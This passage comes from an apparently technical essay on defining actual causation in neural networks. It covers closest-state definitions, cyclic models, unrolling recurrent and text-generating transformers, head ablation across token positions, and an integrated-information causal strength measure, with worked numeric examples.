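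The choice of permitted statements matters as much as the ordering. If C can be any "either … or" statement, every true statement becomes a cause of every other true statement. If C can use only a limited kind of "either … or", the definition agrees with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, but Halpern and Pass prove this only for acyclic models.

For our two units in state (1, 0), suppose the possible states are the three solutions. In the other two solutions, Y is above 0 and X is below 0.5, so Y = 0 is a cause of the "yes" under any ordering. Whether Z = 1 is a cause depends on the ordering. If the closest state is the one that changes the fewest values, removing Z leaves X at 1, so Z = 1 is not a cause. If we treat the state with X = 0 as closer, Z = 1 is a cause. Once we have an ordering, the definition determines what counts as a cause, but the network's equations don't determine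 the ordering.

Even a loop with unique solutions may not fit any ordering. Halpern proved that such models and closest-state models can disagree. Three units that start at 0 illustrate the problem:

- N₁ = ReLU(N₃ − N₂)
- N₂ = ReLU(N₁ − N₃)
- N₃ = ReLU(N₂ − N₁)

Setting N₁ to 1 gives the state (1, 1, 0), setting N₂ to 1 gives (0, 1, 1), and setting N₃ to 1 gives (1, 0, 1). An ordering of states by closeness can reproduce the second result only if (0, 1, 1) is the closest state with N₂ = 1, and therefore closer than (1, 1, 0). By the same reasoning, (1, 0, 1) must be closer than (0, 1, 1), and (1, 1, 0) must be closer than (1, 0, 1). No ordering can satisfy all three requirements.

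The definition also allows backtracking, in which the closest state has a different context. If Billy would have stayed home only on a day when Suzy did too, then his throw counts as a cause of the broken bottle. For a neural network, backtracking would mean imagining a different prompt whenever we imagine a different activation. Halpern and Pass show that we can prevent backtracking by including the context in C, which is sensible when explaining one run because the prompt is known.

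### Giving each step its own variables

We can often remove a loop by using separate variables for each step, a procedure called unrolling. For the two units, X₁ depends on Y₀, Y₁ on X₁, X₂ on Y₁, and so on. No variable depends on a later one, so every intervention has exactly one result.

Unrolling also lets us explain why the network settled in a particular state. If Y starts at 0.3, the successive pairs are (0.4, 0.2), (0.6, 0) and (1, 0), so the answer settles on "yes". If Y starts at 0.4, the pairs are (0.2, 0.6) and (0, 1), so it settles on "no". The starting value Y₀ = 0.3 is therefore a but-for cause of the "yes". We could not express this in the model with only X and Y.

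However, the result depends on information that the original equations leave out. If X and Y both start at 0 and X updates first, the pair moves to (1, 0) and stays there. If both update at once, it alternates between (1, 1) and (0, 0) forever. As *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* explains, solutions to cyclic equations can represent equilibria, and a process may never reach one. Repeatedly applying X = 1 + ReLU(X) from 0 also never reaches an equilibrium, although each value it produces (1, 2, 3 and so on) is well defined.

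Most networks with loops can be unrolled because a program actually runs them step by step:

| Network | One variable per component | One variable per component and step |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one forward pass | acyclic | acyclic |
| Recurrent network, which feeds its state into the next step | cyclic | acyclic |
| Looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly | cyclic | acyclic |
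| Transformer generating text | cyclic | acyclic |
| Model defined by a fixed point | cyclic | the definition has no steps |

A fixed-point model defines its hidden state as a solution h of the equation h = f(h, x), where x is the input. A program finds h through a series of steps, and two programs could reach the same h through different steps. If we unrolled those steps, the causes we found would partly describe the program's search method. If h is unique for every input, it seems better to treat the whole fixed-point calculation as a single component, which Bongers and colleagues' result allows.

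*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about testing circuits, argues that acyclic structural models are a poor fit for cycles, continuous time and the way information accumulates in the residual stream. It recommends causal spaces, which describe effects on events without first choosing variables, but doesn't define actual cause for them. I agree about cycles and continuous time, but the residual stream is less of a problem because a single forward pass is acyclic.

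### One head at many steps

Unrolling multiplies the number of variables. Suppose GPT-2 small reads a 20-token prompt and generates 100 more tokens. It processes 119 tokens, since the last one is not fed back in, so its 144 heads have 17,136 separate values. Even a search limited to one head, with one replacement value at each position, would have 3¹¹⁹ cases, or about 6 × 10⁵⁶.

To say that a head was part of the cause, a researcher needs a rule for combining its values at different positions. One rule is to count the head if its value at any position is part of a cause. Another is to treat all its values as one component and change them together. If a head is active at two positions and either value is enough to produce the answer, each value is only part of a joint cause, but under the second rule the whole head is a cause by itself.

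The rules' results can differ more seriously if a head's contributions at different positions cancel. For example, if a head outputs h₁ = 1 at one position and h₂ = 1 at another, and Y = 1 + h₁ − h₂, then setting h₁ to 0 lowers Y from 1 to 0. So h₁ = 1 is a cause of Y being at least 0.5. But setting both outputs to 0 leaves Y at 1, so a researcher who ablates the head at every position would conclude that it had no effect on Y.

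Changing a component once can also have a different effect from holding it at a new value. In the loop with s = 0.5, both units return to 2/3 after we set X to 0 for one step. If we hold X at 0, Y rises to 1 and stays there. In the loop with s = 2, where X updates first, a single change moves the network permanently from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

During text generation, a late head influences the next token, which influences the early heads at the next position, and these influence the late head again. A graph with one node per head therefore has a cycle, although the unrolled network does not. If each node contains the head's values at every position, we can still compute them one position at a time, so every intervention has exactly one result. This is no longer guaranteed if we replace those values with a single number, such as the head's average activation, because runs with the same averages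 can continue differently.

When a model generates text, we also have a new choice of witness set. If we change a head early in a written chain of reasoning, we can let the model write a new continuation or hold the later tokens at their actual values. Holding them isolates the influence that reaches the answer through internal activations instead of through the text. If the text changes, the fortieth token may belong to a different sentence, so comparing the heads at that position may no longer make sense. Defining the outcome by the final answer is therefore safer than defining it by the token at a fixed position. If the model picks tokens at random, we should also treat the random draws as part of the context and reuse them in both runs.

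### Causes from one step to the next

In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) include the steps in their definition by looking for the causes of one state of a system in the state immediately before it. The system's units have discrete values, and each unit's value depends only on values at the previous step. The method comes from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness.

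To measure the influence of an earlier value, we fix that value and set the other earlier units to every possible combination, giving each combination equal weight. This gives the average probability of the later value. We compare it with the average when no earlier value is fixed:

strength = log₂(probability with the earlier value fixed / probability with nothing fixed).

The result is in bits. A positive number means that the earlier value made the later one more likely.

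Their opening example has two units, each receiving input from both. One turns on if either was on (OR), and the other turns on only if both were on (AND). The OR unit is on and the AND unit is off, and both keep these values at the next step. With neither earlier value fixed, the OR unit turns on in three of four cases, a probability of 0.75. Fixing its own earlier value at 1 raises the probability to 1, a strength of log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. Fixing the AND unit's earlier value at 0 instead lowers the probability to 0.5, a strength of −0.585 bits.

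Applying the formula to both units, and to the case in which both start on, gives:

| Later value | Earlier values (OR, AND) | OR unit's value | AND unit's value | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR unit on | 1, 0 | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 |
| AND unit off | 1, 0 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| OR unit on | 1, 1 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| AND unit on | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A larger cause has to add something beyond its parts. In the first two rows the pair adds nothing, so each unit's own earlier value is the cause of its later one. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the same result. The third row is a case of overdetermination, where the modified definition treats the pair as one joint cause. The measure instead makes each earlier value as strong a cause as the pair, which is closer to the definitions based on sufficient sets.

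The measure also applies to our two inhibiting units if we restrict them to the values 0 and 1 and update both at once. In state (1, 0), the earlier Y = 0 raises the probability of X = 1 from 0.5 to 1, a strength of one bit, while the earlier X = 1 has no effect on that probability. The two units no longer cause each other's values at the same moment, because each responds to the other's previous value.

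The definition by Albantakis and colleagues also measures how strongly an earlier value constrains several later ones together, which the Halpern–Pearl definition does not. But their definition averages over all combinations of values, which gives full weight to states the network may never reach, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of units.

The account also covers only one step at a time. According to the paper, we could apply the formula across several steps, but it would then ignore the actual values in between. We had to hold those values fixed to distinguish P from its backup. A transformer would also need extra variables to fit the required structure, because its layers use results from much earlier layers and tokens, and each result would have to be copied forward until a layer used it.
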